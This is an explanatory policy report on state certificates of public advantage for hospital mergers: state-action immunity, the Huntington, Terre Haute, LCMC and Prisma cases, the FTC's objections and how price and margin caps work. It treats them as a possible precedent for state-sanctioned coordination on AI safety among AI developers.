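# Hospital certificates of public advantage as a precedent for state-licensed coordination on AI safety

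## What a certificate of public advantage is

A certificate of public advantage (COPA) is a state approval that lets competing hospitals merge or collaborate when federal antitrust law would otherwise prevent it. In exchange, the hospitals accept ongoing state supervision. Virginia calls its version a cooperative agreement. As the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Well Does State Supervision of Hospital Mergers Work* (2019) describes it, the state accepts a merger that reduces or eliminates competition, and the hospital commits to public-benefit investments and slower cost growth. About twenty states have a COPA law. Hospitals have completed about ten mergers under these laws since the 1990s, most in places where the merging hospitals were the only two general hospitals.

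The arrangement is relevant to AI policy because American states licensed competitors to stop competing and then had to supervise them. AI developers that agreed to delay a release, or to withhold a model until it passed common tests, could be challenged under the same federal antitrust law. A state that wanted to protect their agreement would have to rely on the same legal doctrine.

### Hospital bargaining and market concentration

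Private insurers in the United States negotiate rates with each hospital separately, and an insurer's main leverage is that it can leave a hospital out of its plan. In a town with two general hospitals, if one asks for too much, the insurer can sign with only the other and still sell a plan that local employers will buy. The expensive hospital would lose those patients, so it has a reason to settle for less. If the two hospitals come under one owner, the insurer's only alternative is a plan with no hospital in town. Hardly anyone would buy that plan, so the owner can demand higher rates.

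The Federal Trade Commission enforces federal antitrust law alongside the Justice Department and has opposed the recent COPA mergers. FTC staff (2022) say that patients pay for the higher rates through premiums, copayments and deductibles, and employees through lower wages and thinner benefits. They add that nonprofit hospitals use their market power much as for-profit ones do. This is relevant because most COPA hospitals are nonprofits, including 85 percent of the 39 that Chun, Duarte and colleagues (2025) studied in *Evaluating Substitutes for Federal Antitrust*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper.

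Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. Suppose a town has two hospitals, one treating 60 percent of the patients and the other 40 percent. The index is 60² + 40² = 5,200. If the two merge, the index rises to its maximum, 100² = 10,000. In general, a merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, here 2 × 60 × 40 = 4,800. A merger of two large rivals therefore raises the index far more than a large hospital's purchase of a tiny one.

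Chun and colleagues calculated the index from hospital beds within 25 miles. After the seven mergers that they classed as COPA mergers and could study, it averaged 3,089, up 410 points. After 44 mergers that went ahead without state conditions, it averaged 1,849, up 69. The COPA average looks low given that most of those mergers removed the only local rival, probably because it covers all the hospitals in the merging systems, including some that were far from any of the other partner's.

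### State-action immunity

A state can exempt a merger from federal antitrust law because of *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a case about a California program that kept raisins off the market to support their price. The Supreme Court decided that Congress had intended the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, to restrict private businesses, not states. A state may therefore replace competition with regulation. Under this doctrine, called state-action immunity, federal antitrust law does not apply to private conduct that a state has chosen to substitute for competition and actively supervises.

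In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Court stated two conditions that private firms must meet to claim the immunity:

- **Clear articulation:** state law must show that the state meant to displace competition.
- **Active supervision:** state officials must review the private conduct and have the power to reject or change it.

California failed the supervision requirement because its law bound wine merchants to resale prices that the producers had set, and no state official checked whether those prices were reasonable.

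Later decisions tightened both conditions. In *FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System* (2013), the Court held that Georgia had not clearly articulated a policy against competition merely by giving local hospital authorities a general power to buy hospitals. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), it held that a state board controlled by practicing dentists also needs active state supervision, because its members compete in the market they regulate. In a talk recorded in the FTC's *Workshop Transcript* (2019), James Blumstein, who teaches constitutional law and health policy at Vanderbilt, put more weight on two earlier cases, *Patrick v. Burget* (1988) and *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992). He read them as requiring actual, not just theoretical, supervision by a visible and politically accountable agency.

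The immunity does not depend on whether the arrangement benefits the public. Blumstein pointed out that the Court has so far required only that a state adopt the regulation as its own and take political responsibility for it. He thought it was still unsettled how often and how closely officials must review a merged hospital.

Louisiana built its COPA statute around the two conditions. The law gives the state's Department of Justice "direct supervision and control" over certified deals, as quoted in a federal court's *Order and Reasons* (2023). The case concerned LCMC Health, a nonprofit system in New Orleans that had bought three Tulane University hospitals from the for-profit chain HCA under a COPA, for a reported $150 million. The FTC argued that LCMC still had to submit to federal review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Federal judge sides with LCMC Health, Louisiana over FTC's challenge*.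 In response, the State of Louisiana's *Motion to Intervene* (2023) cited *Parker* and the state's own "clearly articulated" policies. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana dismissed the FTC's claims in *Louisiana Children's Medical Center v. Attorney General of the United States* (2023). In that court, at least, a COPA exempted the buyer from federal review before the deal and protected the deal itself from challenge.

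### Why states wanted these laws

COPA laws grew out of an older tradition of health planning, whose main tool was the certificate of need (CON). A hospital needs this permit before it opens or expands a facility or makes a large capital investment. *Considerations for state-imposed conditions on healthcare provider transactions* (Montague, Davison and colleagues, 2023) counts 35 states with CON programs. A CON gives no protection from antitrust law, and some CON agencies have no authority over mergers.

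New York passed the first CON law in 1964, and nearly every state had one by the early 1980s, according to the review *Certificate of need laws*. Legislators wanted to stop hospitals from duplicating each other's facilities and to keep newcomers from taking only the patients who pay well. The two permits can reinforce each other, since a CON law may keep a rival from opening near a hospital that a COPA has turned into a monopoly. The FTC addressed that barrier in its 2015 settlement with Phoebe Putney. Chun and colleagues report that the settlement barred the hospital for up to five years from objecting to regulatory applications by potential competitors.

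Blumstein explained the COPA laws as the product of a conflict between two views of medical care. In the professional view, patients know too little to judge what they are buying, so physicians and hospitals should decide how much care to provide and how good it must be, without letting money sway their judgment. Coordination among hospitals is then sound planning, and a hospital that earns a surplus on some patients can spend it on others who cannot pay. In the market view, patients should get better information, and they and their insurers should decide. Competition drives out surplus profit, which removes the money for treating patients who cannot pay. Blumstein observed that eliminating what planners call "wasteful duplication" looks, in antitrust terms, a lot like competitors dividing up territory. He treated the two views as ends of a continuum and did not think either was simply right.

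The market view gained ground from the 1970s, when the Supreme Court refused to exempt the learned professions from antitrust law. In 1986 Congress repealed much of the federal planning system, including the incentives for states to keep CON laws. Blumstein reads the hospital cooperation laws as pushback by states, which used their freedom under *Parker* to keep some room for the professional view. The case for letting AI developers coordinate is similar. In both, the worry is that competition reduces something buyers will not pay for on their own, whether unprofitable care or safety work.

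Several legislatures passed COPA laws with a particular deal in mind, so this account explains the arguments for the laws better than their timing. According to Chun and colleagues, the two private hospitals in Asheville lobbied for North Carolina's 1993 law. West Virginia passed its law in March 2016, while the FTC was litigating against a merger of two hospitals in Huntington. Indiana's 2021 law covers only hospitals in mainly rural counties under a population cap, with a further limit tied to the state's trauma system, according to The Source on Healthcare Price and Competition's *States with Certificate of Public Advantage (COPA) Laws*. FTC staff immediately linked the law to a possible merger in Terre Haute. The hospitals in such cases usually argued that one partner would have to close or cut services without the merger, which the FTC disputes.

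### The laws and mergers so far

Wisconsin passed the first COPA law in 1991. Its test is whether the likely benefits of an agreement "substantially outweigh" the disadvantages of reduced competition, and other states' laws use similar tests. Montana followed in 1993 and South Carolina in 1994. Chun and colleagues count 25 states that have had a COPA law at some time. Six had repealed theirs by 2024, leaving 19. Other counts differ slightly, perhaps partly because some people leave out very narrow statutes. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Tools to Challenge Big Medicine*, a web page advocating repeal, gives 18.

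It is hard to tell whether any state has repealed or passed a certificate law since 2024. The latest repeal on the FTC's running list of its work in the states is Maine's, which the agency learned of in 2023. The *Healthcare Consolidation Competition State Legislation Tracker*, which the law firm Duane Morris updated in June 2026, includes Alabama's Rural Health Antitrust Immunity Act, a possible addition to the 19.

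Chun and colleagues count ten COPA mergers, but their count includes Phoebe Putney's 2011 purchase of a rival in Albany, Georgia, which they concede was "not a COPA merger per se." The parties to that purchase relied on a county hospital authority's claim to immunity, which the Supreme Court rejected in 2013, after the purchase had gone through. The count also omits LCMC's purchase of the Tulane hospitals, which Louisiana's attorney general approved in December 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *LCMC can't close any HCA hospitals it acquired, judge rules*. Removing Phoebe Putney and adding LCMC leaves the total at ten.

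Indiana has since issued a certificate allowing Union Hospital to acquire Terre Haute Regional Hospital, the only other acute care hospital in Vigo County, according to The Source on Healthcare Price and Competition's *Certificate of Public Advantage (COPA)*. The table lists all eleven certified deals.

| Hospital system and place | Year | General hospitals left to compete | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
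| HealthSpan, Minnesota | 1994 | Some | Oversight over; Minnesota repealed its law |
| Mission Health, Asheville, North Carolina | 1995 agreement, 1998 merger | None | Oversight over; HCA bought the system in 2019 |
| Benefis Health, Great Falls, Montana | 1996 | None | Oversight over, under a state law of 2007 |
| Palmetto Health, Columbia, South Carolina | 1998 | Four in the wider area | Now part of Prisma Health; certificate in force as of 2022 |
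| MaineHealth and Southern Maine Medical Center | 2009 | Some | Expired in 2015 |
| Cabell Huntington and St. Mary's, Huntington, West Virginia | 2016 certificate, 2018 merger | None | Due to end in 2024 or 2025 (sources differ) |
| Ballad Health, northeastern Tennessee and southwestern Virginia | 2018 | None of significance | In force; a Tennessee bill of 2026 would end that state's oversight in 2028 |
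| Hendrick Health, Abilene, Texas | 2020 | None | In force |
| Shannon Health, San Angelo, Texas | 2020 | None | In force |
| LCMC Health and three Tulane hospitals, New Orleans area, Louisiana | 2022 certificate | At least one other system | FTC's claims dismissed in 2023 |
| Union Hospital and Terre Haute Regional, Indiana | Certificate after March 2025 | None in the county | Certificate issued |

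FTC staff also count ten COPAs in their 2022 paper but list only nine hospital systems, probably because Ballad needed approval from two states. They say that seven of the ten COPAs allowed the only two general hospitals in a local region to merge, and that the merged hospital had a dominant market share even in the other three cases. The figure of seven fits the table if Ballad counts twice and HealthSpan, Palmetto and MaineHealth are the exceptions.

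The dates fall into two clusters, with only MaineHealth's merger between them. Blumstein explains the gap by arguing that *Patrick* and *Ticor* made hospitals afraid of intrusive oversight, and that they returned to COPAs once the FTC began to win hospital merger cases and supervision seemed worth accepting. His account of the return is plausible, but the two rulings explain the gap less well, since the Court decided both before Asheville, Great Falls and Columbia got their certificates.

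### Collaboration without a merger

AI developers that made a safety agreement would remain separate companies, so a certificate for collaboration is a closer precedent than a certificate for a merger. COPA statutes provide for collaboration too. Louisiana's covers cooperative agreements and joint ventures as well as mergers and consolidations, and Alabama's covers joint purchasing and shared services among rural providers. Joseph Simons, the FTC's chairman, noted at the workshop in 2019 that Texas had expanded its law to cover hospital mergers only that year.

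It is not known how often states have certified collaborations of this kind. The FTC and Chun and colleagues compiled lists of mergers, but nobody seems to have made an equivalent list of lesser agreements. There is some evidence of such agreements. In 2015 the FTC sent New York's health department its concerns about three COPA applications under the state's Delivery System Reform Incentive Program, a Medicaid reform that encouraged separate providers to form networks. The agency's summary does not include New York's decisions.

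Asheville is the one well-documented example. Chun and colleagues write that when Memorial Mission Hospital and St. Joseph's Hospital lobbied for North Carolina's law, the hospitals said they wanted a partnership and would keep their separate identities. In December 1995 they made an agreement under the law for certain collaborative activities. In 1998 Mission bought St. Joseph's outright, and the state amended the agreement to approve the merger.

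## How hospitals obtain a certificate, and why the FTC objects

Hospitals that want a certificate apply to a state agency, usually the health department. They describe the deal and try to show that its benefits will outweigh the harm from lost competition. The agency questions them, hears from the public and antitrust officials, negotiates conditions and decides.

### From application to decision

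The Indiana Department of Health's *Application for Certificate of Public Advantage Determination* (2025) sets out a two-part test. The department must find that the merger's likely benefits would improve health outcomes, access to care and quality for the people the hospitals serve, and that all the likely benefits together outweigh the disadvantages of reduced competition. South Carolina's agency must also find that the loss of competition is reasonably necessary to obtain the benefits, according to *Latest Developments in Health Care Consolidation* (2021), an alert from the law firm Maynard Nexsen.

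The South Carolina requirement matters because hospitals can produce many of the usual benefits without merging. The *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2016) lists shared electronic records, joint purchasing and coordinated care as examples. An agency that only weighs benefits against harms may credit a merger with gains the hospitals could have made without it. AI developers asking a state to approve a joint safety program would probably also have to explain why each could not run the program alone.

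The state health department usually decides whether to grant a certificate, often after consulting the attorney general, but in Louisiana and Montana the state's justice department has granted them. The attorney general's influence therefore varies by state. Louisiana's attorney general issued LCMC's certificate, and West Virginia's agreed with the health agency's approval of the merger in Huntington. In Indiana, the health department approved the merger in Terre Haute although the attorney general opposed it.

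Most of the evidence comes from the applicants, and much of it is prediction. The FTC can legally require more evidence. In Terre Haute, its staff issued civil investigative demands, which are mandatory requests for information, and reviewed thousands of the hospitals' business documents. In merger investigations, FTC staff also generally talk to insurers and employers and analyze hospital discharge data. They point out that state health departments must weigh similar factors but often have expertise in other areas.

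States also take comments from the public. About 245 people attended the Indiana department's meeting in Terre Haute in May 2025, and 44 spoke. The department counted about 63 percent of the speakers in favor of the merger and 25 percent against. The speakers included current and retired employees of the two hospitals, so the count is a poor measure of the town's opinion.

Hospitals negotiate the conditions with the state. The Terre Haute hospitals offered 45 commitments, ranging from prices to population health. During the review they added 11 more and revised several others. The department then drafted its own terms and negotiated those with the buyer too.

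### Cabell Huntington and St. Mary's

Cabell Huntington Hospital announced in November 2014 that it intended to buy St. Mary's Medical Center, three miles away and the only other hospital in Huntington, West Virginia. The state's attorney general approved the purchase on July 30, 2015, in an agreement that imposed conditions on the hospitals, according to JD Supra's *FTC Dismisses Challenge to Hospital*. At the time, West Virginia had no law to protect the deal from federal antitrust enforcement.

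In November 2015 the FTC issued an administrative complaint alleging that the purchase would create a near-monopoly over inpatient care and outpatient surgery in four counties. The trial was due to begin on April 5, 2016, according to the law firm Jones Day (2018). The legislature passed Senate Bill 597 on March 12, three days after FTC staff sent the House of Delegates a comment on it. The new law let the state grant antitrust immunity to cooperative agreements between academic medical centers and other providers. The FTC and the hospitals agreed to postpone the trial while the state reviewed the deal.

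The West Virginia Health Care Authority approved the agreement on June 22, and the attorney general concurred. On July 6 the FTC voted 3–0 to dismiss its complaint, less than four months after the bill passed and before the case went to trial. Foley, the law firm that represented St. Mary's, thought this was perhaps the first time the FTC had dropped an active hospital merger case because of state-action immunity.

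The state senator who introduced the bill represented the county where both hospitals stood. He argued that the state should decide the matter, not Washington, because West Virginians better understood local needs, according to the National Law Review. Cabell Huntington's officials said the merger would improve quality and expand services at a prudent cost, according to AHA's *FTC drops challenge West Virginia hospital merger* (2016). The FTC said in its statement that it still had concerns about the deal. It dismissed the complaint "without prejudice," which left it free to sue again, and warned that it might not step aside in other cases.

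The hospitals merged in May 2018. The state required annual reports, reviewed the merged system's rates, prohibited certain contracting practices and set commitments on quality. It also required the owner to keep St. Mary's open as a free-standing general hospital for at least seven years.

Soon after the approval, the legislature weakened the Authority, which had to enforce these terms. According to FTC staff, it abolished the Authority's salaried board, including the members who had approved the certificate, and cut the agency's funding by half. Large staff cuts removed the people who had evaluated the application. The legislature also placed the Authority, which had been independent, under the state's health department, but left it responsible for supervising the merged hospitals.

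The cuts matter legally because the immunity depends on active supervision, not just on a statute that promises it. FTC staff do not claim that the legislature made the cuts to help the hospitals, and they give no evidence of particular failures afterward. South Carolina similarly cut funding in 2013 for the program that included its COPA oversight. In both states, the hospitals had merged, or had permission to merge, on the basis of oversight that a later budget could reduce.

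### The FTC's case against certificates

FTC staff set out their general case against certificates in an August 2022 paper for state lawmakers. They advised states without a COPA law not to pass one, states with a law but no active certificate to repeal it, and states already supervising a merged hospital to approve no new applications. The paper reviews past certificates at length and answers the arguments hospitals make when they lobby for these laws.

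Hospitals often claim financial distress, citing low payment rates and falling admissions. They or their supporters may also warn that one hospital will close without the merger. FTC staff answer that in each of the last four COPA mergers they had investigated, the hospitals had enough money to continue independently. They also say that a hospital that is really failing does not need a certificate, because the FTC is unlikely to challenge its sale. In 2009, for example, the FTC ended an investigation into a hospital purchase in Temple, Texas, after finding that the hospital would probably have closed and had no other viable buyer.

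When Union Hospital wanted to buy Terre Haute Regional from the chain HCA, public discussion often assumed that Regional would otherwise close. *Federal Trade Commission Supplemental Staff Submission to Indiana Health Department* (2025) used Medicare cost reports to check that assumption. In 2022 Regional earned $16.6 million on total income of $112.7 million, a margin of about 15 percent, which was higher than at 83 percent of the other hospitals in the data. Neither of the hospitals' two applications said that Regional would close. Union's chief executive had told legislators in 2021, "I do not believe the other system would leave the community."

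Those numbers make an imminent closure look unlikely, but Regional was also shrinking, with total income down 21 percent between 2018 and 2022. The 2025 application described departing physicians and reduced services over the previous year, but the cost reports end in 2022 and can't be used to check this. A hospital can remain profitable while it cuts services, and a state may reasonably care about that. The failing-firm argument in antitrust law covers a hospital that is about to close, but is much less useful when a town's second hospital is gradually reducing its services.

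FTC staff also listed six hospital mergers that the parties abandoned after challenges over the previous decade. None of the hospitals up for sale had closed. Three kept their owners, and other buyers took over the rest. In one of the six deals, the hospital company CHS wanted to sell two North Carolina hospitals to Novant Health. The defendants told a court that the hospitals could not keep losing money and that no other buyer was waiting. The trial judge believed them, but an appeals court halted the purchase and the parties abandoned it. Duke University Health System then bought one of the hospitals for $280 million, a price similar to Novant's, and a local system bought the other.

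The list is good evidence that the FTC can tell a failing hospital from a healthy one. It is weaker evidence for the staff's claim that closure warnings are usually false, because by their own account they leave truly failing hospitals alone. The list therefore contains only hospitals they had already judged likely to survive.

A related argument for COPAs is that they protect access to care, especially in rural areas. When South Carolina's legislature passed its COPA law, it found that cooperation would improve access to needed services there and make rural hospitals more likely to stay open. FTC staff respond that merging hospitals often expect to save money by consolidating facilities, ending services and cutting jobs. They advise lawmakers to compare the promises about access with the plans for achieving those savings.

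In Terre Haute, Union moved labor and delivery and wound care from Regional into its own hospital on the day of the merger, according to Giant FM's *Merger Finalized Between Union Health and Terre Haute Regional Hospital*. Union had disclosed the move in its application, and said it would improve quality and access to specialists. That may be right, since one larger maternity unit can be easier to staff than two small ones, but it leaves patients with one place to go instead of two. FTC staff claim that competition works better than certificates even in struggling rural areas. That claim is hard to assess for maternity care, because the COPA studies they summarize mostly measure prices and don't help much in predicting whether a small town will keep its maternity ward.

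Hospitals also promise savings from ending "wasteful duplication," such as two nearby hospitals buying the same expensive equipment. FTC staff suspect that hospitals sometimes want to avoid competition rather than expense. The staff cite research in which many mergers failed to produce significant savings. They also defend some duplication, because a second machine can shorten waits and lets patients get a scan when the first one breaks down. States have tried to make sure that any savings reach the public. Indiana, for instance, requires the merged hospital to reinvest what it saves, though this helps only if the merger produces savings.

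Hospitals also argue that a larger combined patient base would let them do more to prevent illness. FTC staff say that hospitals can usually pursue such programs alone. Union's chief executive complained that none of his opponents had offered other ideas for improving health in Vigo County, where Terre Haute is. The staff replied that the purpose of blocking a harmful merger is to keep the situation from getting worse. Their reply is reasonable, but so is his complaint, because blocking a merger does not fund any health programs in the county.

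The FTC's paper also discusses wages. Staff cite a study by the economists Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt of mergers that greatly increased concentration among hospital employers. Four years after such a merger, nurses and pharmacy workers earned 6.8 percent less than they would have without it. Staff knew of no certificate that had tried to address this effect. Indiana's later terms include commitments on employment, but the published summary sets no target for wages.

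The remaining disagreement is over whether conditions can replace competition. Hospitals and states say price limits, quality reports and spending commitments can prevent harm from the merger. FTC staff say such conditions are costly to supervise and the merged hospital has strong reasons to evade them. Agencies lose experienced staff and funding over time, while the hospital can keep lobbying for fewer conditions. The price studies that FTC staff cite are more mixed than their advice suggests, since prices in Great Falls tracked those of peer hospitals until supervision ended.

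The FTC staff's argument about revocation is harder to answer. A state's ultimate threat is to withdraw the certificate, but once two hospitals have merged, withdrawal ends the state's oversight and leaves the monopoly in place, so FTC staff called revocation "the opposite of a deterrent." The FTC could in principle then sue to break up the hospital, but staff thought an order restoring the lost competition was highly unlikely.

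In the 2022 paper, FTC staff accept that a genuine regulatory program may sometimes be a proper way to reach an important public goal, even if it limits competition as a side effect. They object that hospital certificates have not delivered the lower costs and better quality used to justify them. An AI safety agreement would have different goals, so this evidence would not settle the FTC's view of it.

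### The same objection under both parties

The FTC opposed the Huntington merger under President Obama, objected to two Texas mergers during President Trump's first term, and published the 2022 paper under President Biden. Its staff opposed the Terre Haute merger in September 2024, under Biden, and again in March 2025, after Trump returned to office. In an April 2026 letter about Ballad, described in Becker's ASC's *More CON controversy in Tennessee*, agency officials were still criticizing the way certificates end.

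Union Health, the parent of Union Hospital, argued in 2025 that Indiana should discount the FTC's comments because the agency opposes all certificates and files nearly identical objections each time. FTC staff answered that they had investigated this merger in detail. They said they object so often because the mergers that reach a COPA agency are mostly bad ones. A certificate takes time and money to obtain and brings years of regulation, so in many cases a hospital will seek one only if its merger would otherwise violate antitrust law. The National Law Review's *Opposition to Renewed COPA Application in Indiana Reveals FTC Leadership’s Views* (2025) paraphrased this as a suggestion that the FTC had "no institutional bias" against COPAs.

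That reply reasonably explains which mergers the FTC sees, but it doesn't fit well with the 2022 advice that states should approve no new applications. A state official learns little from the fact that the FTC objected, but can use its evidence about the particular hospitals, such as Regional's accounts.

### Terre Haute's two applications

Union Health had wanted to acquire Regional since at least 2021, when it began lobbying Indiana for a COPA law, according to Healthcare Dive. Only hospitals in Vigo County could qualify under the law that passed. Union and Regional applied on September 14, 2023, and the health department asked for more information three times. In September 2024, FTC staff and the state's attorney general, Todd Rokita, urged the department to refuse the application. The FTC calculated that the merged system would provide 74 percent of inpatient care for commercially insured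 county residents.

The hospitals withdrew the application on November 22, 2024, days before the decision was due, and filed a new one on February 5, 2025. FTC staff found little new in it. They noted that most of the promised quality measures only required Union to report results, so Union could comply without improving anything. They also objected that the promised price limits would last seven years at most, and might end after five if Union gave up the certificate. Rokita opposed the merger again in April.

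Legislators were also reconsidering the 2021 law. Senator Ed Charbonneau, who had co-authored it, co-authored a bill that barred applications after May 13, 2025, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Terre Haute hospital merger to move forward after state approval*. The governor signed the bill in April. The hospitals that had asked for the COPA program already had an application pending, so the ban affected only other hospitals.

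The department approved the merger on November 9, 2025. It accepted much of the FTC's analysis, finding that the merger was presumptively anticompetitive because it would create a monopoly in inpatient acute care in the county, and that the hospitals could not rebut that presumption with the usual antitrust defenses. But it concluded that the benefits outweighed the harm under strengthened conditions. State officials predicted lower prices and more services, according to Giant FM's *IDOH Approves Union Regional Hospital Merger*.

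Some of the final terms address weaknesses the FTC had identified. Union must keep its average price at or below 265 percent of what Medicare pays. The pricing commitments last about ten years even if Union ends the certificate at the earliest date, and they survive revocation. The department will grade every commitment pass or fail each year. The governor appoints two voting members of Union's board, and Union pays the reasonable costs of supervision. The objectors failed to stop the certificate but probably improved its terms, although the department does not credit particular changes to them.

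Other terms are more lenient. When Union reports a breach, the department reviews the notice and investigates as far as necessary. But it may demand a plan of correction or impose a fine only if the breach is a "significant violation" or is similar to an earlier one. Union may also end the certificate after five years, and the department must agree if Union files the notice properly. The merger took effect on December 13, 2025, according to Union Health (2025). It is too early to judge its effect on prices.

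### The Texas approvals

Texas moved faster. Its Health and Human Services Commission approved two mergers, Hendrick's in Abilene and Shannon's in San Angelo, in October 2020, the year after the state's law first covered mergers. After preliminary investigations of both, FTC staff had sent the state commission their objections that September. They expected the mergers to raise prices, lower quality and depress nurses' wages.

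The conditions were light, mainly rate review and reporting. In 2022, FTC staff thought it was too early to measure the results. Shannon still holds an annual public meeting about its certificate. At the September 30, 2026 meeting, some residents spoke against the hospital and its merger with its former competitor, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Shannon Hospital’s COPA Meeting Gives Public Chance to Sound Off* (2026). Six years after the approval, they had no rival general hospital in town to switch to.

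### Whether LCMC had to notify the federal agencies

In Huntington and Terre Haute, the FTC at least had time to investigate before the hospitals merged. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 normally guarantees that time by requiring companies planning a deal above a certain size to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait 30 days. The dispute over LCMC's purchase of the Tulane hospitals in Louisiana was about whether a certificate also removes this duty.

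Louisiana's attorney general issued the certificate on December 28, 2022, and LCMC completed the purchase in January 2023, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Seeks to Intervene in COPA-Blessed Merger*. The hospitals had not notified the federal agencies, a fact *Order and Reasons* records as undisputed. In March the FTC told LCMC to halt the acquisition and submit to review. It warned of a penalty of at least $46,517 a day, according to Fierce Healthcare's *LCMC Health petitions courts to toss FTC review*. That is about $17 million a year, on a $150 million purchase. LCMC went to court, and the FTC brought its own suit.

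The FTC and LCMC disagreed about what the immunity covers. The FTC held that the duty to notify it applied despite the certificate. The practical argument for this is that an agency cannot check whether a state's supervision is real if it first hears of a merger after the fact. LCMC answered that the immunity shielded the acquisition entirely. The American Hospital Association (AHA) and five other hospital groups supported LCMC and wrote that the FTC had never before tried to enforce the notification law against a state-controlled merger, according to the AHA's *Hospital coalition urges FTC to abandon unprecedented challenge to state-approved merger*.

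The hospitals won on September 27, 2023. The court read the immunity as covering the federal antitrust laws, including the notification requirement. The law firm Holland & Knight's *State Action Immunity Trumps Federal Pre-Merger Notification Requirements* (2023) described the decision as a welcome clarification for merging hospitals. But a lawyer told Fierce Healthcare that the ruling depended partly on the specific Louisiana certificate and that another federal court could decide differently.

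### Prisma's attempt to extend an old certificate

South Carolina provides the clearest example of a limit on what a certificate can cover. By early 2021 the state had issued only two certificates. One covered Regional HealthPlus, a joint venture of physicians and a hospital in Spartanburg. It is a rare documented case of a certificate for collaboration without a merger. The other dated from 1997 and covered the two Columbia hospitals that became Palmetto Health and later part of Prisma Health.

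In 2020 Prisma wanted to buy three more hospitals and a freestanding emergency department from LifePoint, a for-profit chain. The purchase would have made it the only provider of hospital-based acute care in four counties. According to Maynard Nexsen, LifePoint apparently did not want to go through the public review that a new certificate would require. Prisma instead asked the state health agency to add the hospitals to the 1997 certificate. The agency agreed after a private review, without giving public notice or finding that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

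Lexington Medical Center, one of the few remaining competitors, challenged the decision. So did the city of Columbia and two counties, but they settled with Prisma on undisclosed terms, leaving Lexington to continue alone. Prisma argued that its purchase was not a "cooperative agreement" under the COPA law, so the agency could skip the law's application process and amend the old certificate as it saw fit. Judge Ralph King Anderson III agreed in November 2020 that the purchase was not a cooperative agreement, but this meant that the COPA law could not protect it at all. In a later order, he confirmed that the acquisition did not qualify for a new certificate and that Prisma could not bring the assets under the old one, as FITSNews' *South Carolina Hospital Battle Court Ruling Imperils Prisma’s Expansion Plans* (2021) reported.

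FTC staff describe the ruling as the first known decision that a change to a certificate failed under the state-action doctrine. Maynard Nexsen's account suggests that the ruling rested on a narrower ground, the wording of South Carolina's statute. The two descriptions are partly compatible, since an approval that state law does not authorize can hardly express a state policy to displace competition. Prisma appealed, but it and LifePoint abandoned the sale in April 2021. Another health system later bought the hospitals, and FTC staff had no competitive concerns about that buyer.

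## Price and margin caps

A state that lets a town's only two hospitals merge under a certificate of public advantage (COPA) usually limits what the merged hospital can charge or earn. Chun and colleagues found that every COPA so far has capped either price growth or the operating margin, which is the share of revenue left after operating costs. They describe both as price regulation, but a hospital under a margin cap can still raise its prices if it spends the extra revenue.

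### How each cap works

A price-growth cap limits how fast a hospital's negotiated prices may rise. Hospitals charge different insurers different amounts for the same service, so the state first has to calculate an average price. *An Economic Analysis of the Certificate of Public Advantage (COPA) Agreement* (Vistnes 2011), a state-commissioned study of the merged hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, explains how. The state divides the hospital's net revenue from commercial insurers by its number of cases, giving complicated cases more weight. If a hospital collects $50 million for 5,000 weighted cases, its average price is $10,000. A 3 percent cap would let that rise to $10,300 the next year.

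A growth cap limits increases from whatever price the hospital was charging at the start. Vistnes conceded that this would lock in any excessive rates. Indiana avoided the problem in Terre Haute by capping the level of prices rather than their growth. A growth cap that applied to each insurer separately would have another weakness, because a new insurer has no earlier price to compare with. The hospital could charge it a very high rate in the first year and then comply with the cap in later years. Vistnes therefore recommended capping growth in the average price across all commercial insurers.

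Hospitals can also make up for a price cap in ways that do not affect the measured price, such as cutting quality. FTC economist Lien Tran pointed out at the agency's 2019 workshop that a hospital with capped prices can earn more by performing more procedures. Harvard economist Leemore Dafny added that insurers now pay some hospitals for meeting quality targets or sharing financial risk, and that price measures often omit those payments.

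A revenue cap limits what the hospital collects, either in total or per patient. A cap on revenue per patient works much like a price cap. A cap on total revenue removes the gain from performing extra procedures, but a hospital could still comply by treating fewer patients and charging more for each.

A margin cap limits profit as a share of revenue. If *R* is revenue, *C* is cost and *m* is the highest permitted margin, the hospital must keep (*R* − *C*)/*R* at or below *m*. Its revenue can therefore be at most *C*/(1 − *m*), so permitted revenue rises in proportion to cost.

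Suppose the margin cap is 5 percent. A hospital with costs of 100 can collect 100/0.95 = 105.3. If its costs rise to 120, it can collect 120/0.95 = 126.3. With the same number of patients, it can raise its prices 20 percent without breaching the cap. Its permitted profit also rises, from 5.3 to 6.3.

A nonprofit hospital has no shareholders to pay, and Vistnes thought it might find raising prices and spending the proceeds quite attractive. It could renovate its buildings, pay higher salaries, buy new equipment or expand into other towns. Some of this spending would benefit patients, but insurers and patients would pay for all of it through higher prices.

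States still have a reason to use margin caps. A hospital's costs can change in ways that regulators cannot easily observe, such as a rise in the price of supplies. A fixed price cap could then leave the hospital short of money, while a margin cap adjusts automatically. But as Tran noted, a margin cap gives managers little incentive to keep costs down.

A state can add a cost cap, which limits how fast the hospital's cost per patient may grow. In the example above, a cost cap that held costs to 100 would also hold revenue to 105.3. Vistnes stressed that this works only if the cost cap covers everything that the margin cap covers. Otherwise the hospital can spend the extra money on something outside the cost cap, such as buying physicians' practices, and still count the expense when it calculates its margin.

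Any of these caps can also fail if it covers only part of a hospital system. Suppose a system owns one capped hospital and one uncapped hospital with revenue of 500. If the cap reduces revenue at the first hospital by 20, the system can recover the loss by raising prices at the second by 4 percent (20/500), as long as the number of patients there stays the same.

Insurers might normally respond by dropping the uncapped hospital. The system can prevent this by refusing to sell the two hospitals' services separately, which economists call tying. An insurer that cannot sell a plan without the capped hospital then has to accept the higher price at the other one. Vistnes called this "regulatory evasion" and recommended a ban on tying, though he warned that firms can often tie services without clearly breaking such a rule.

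### The caps on Mission Health

Mission Health's certificate in Asheville combined a margin cap with a cost cap. Under the version in force when Vistnes studied it, the system's operating margin over any three years could not exceed the average for comparable hospitals by more than 1 percent, though the cap could never fall below 3 percent. Mission Hospital's cost per patient could not grow faster than a national index of hospital prices. Mission also had to keep its commitments on cost savings, quality and access, and deal fairly with insurers.

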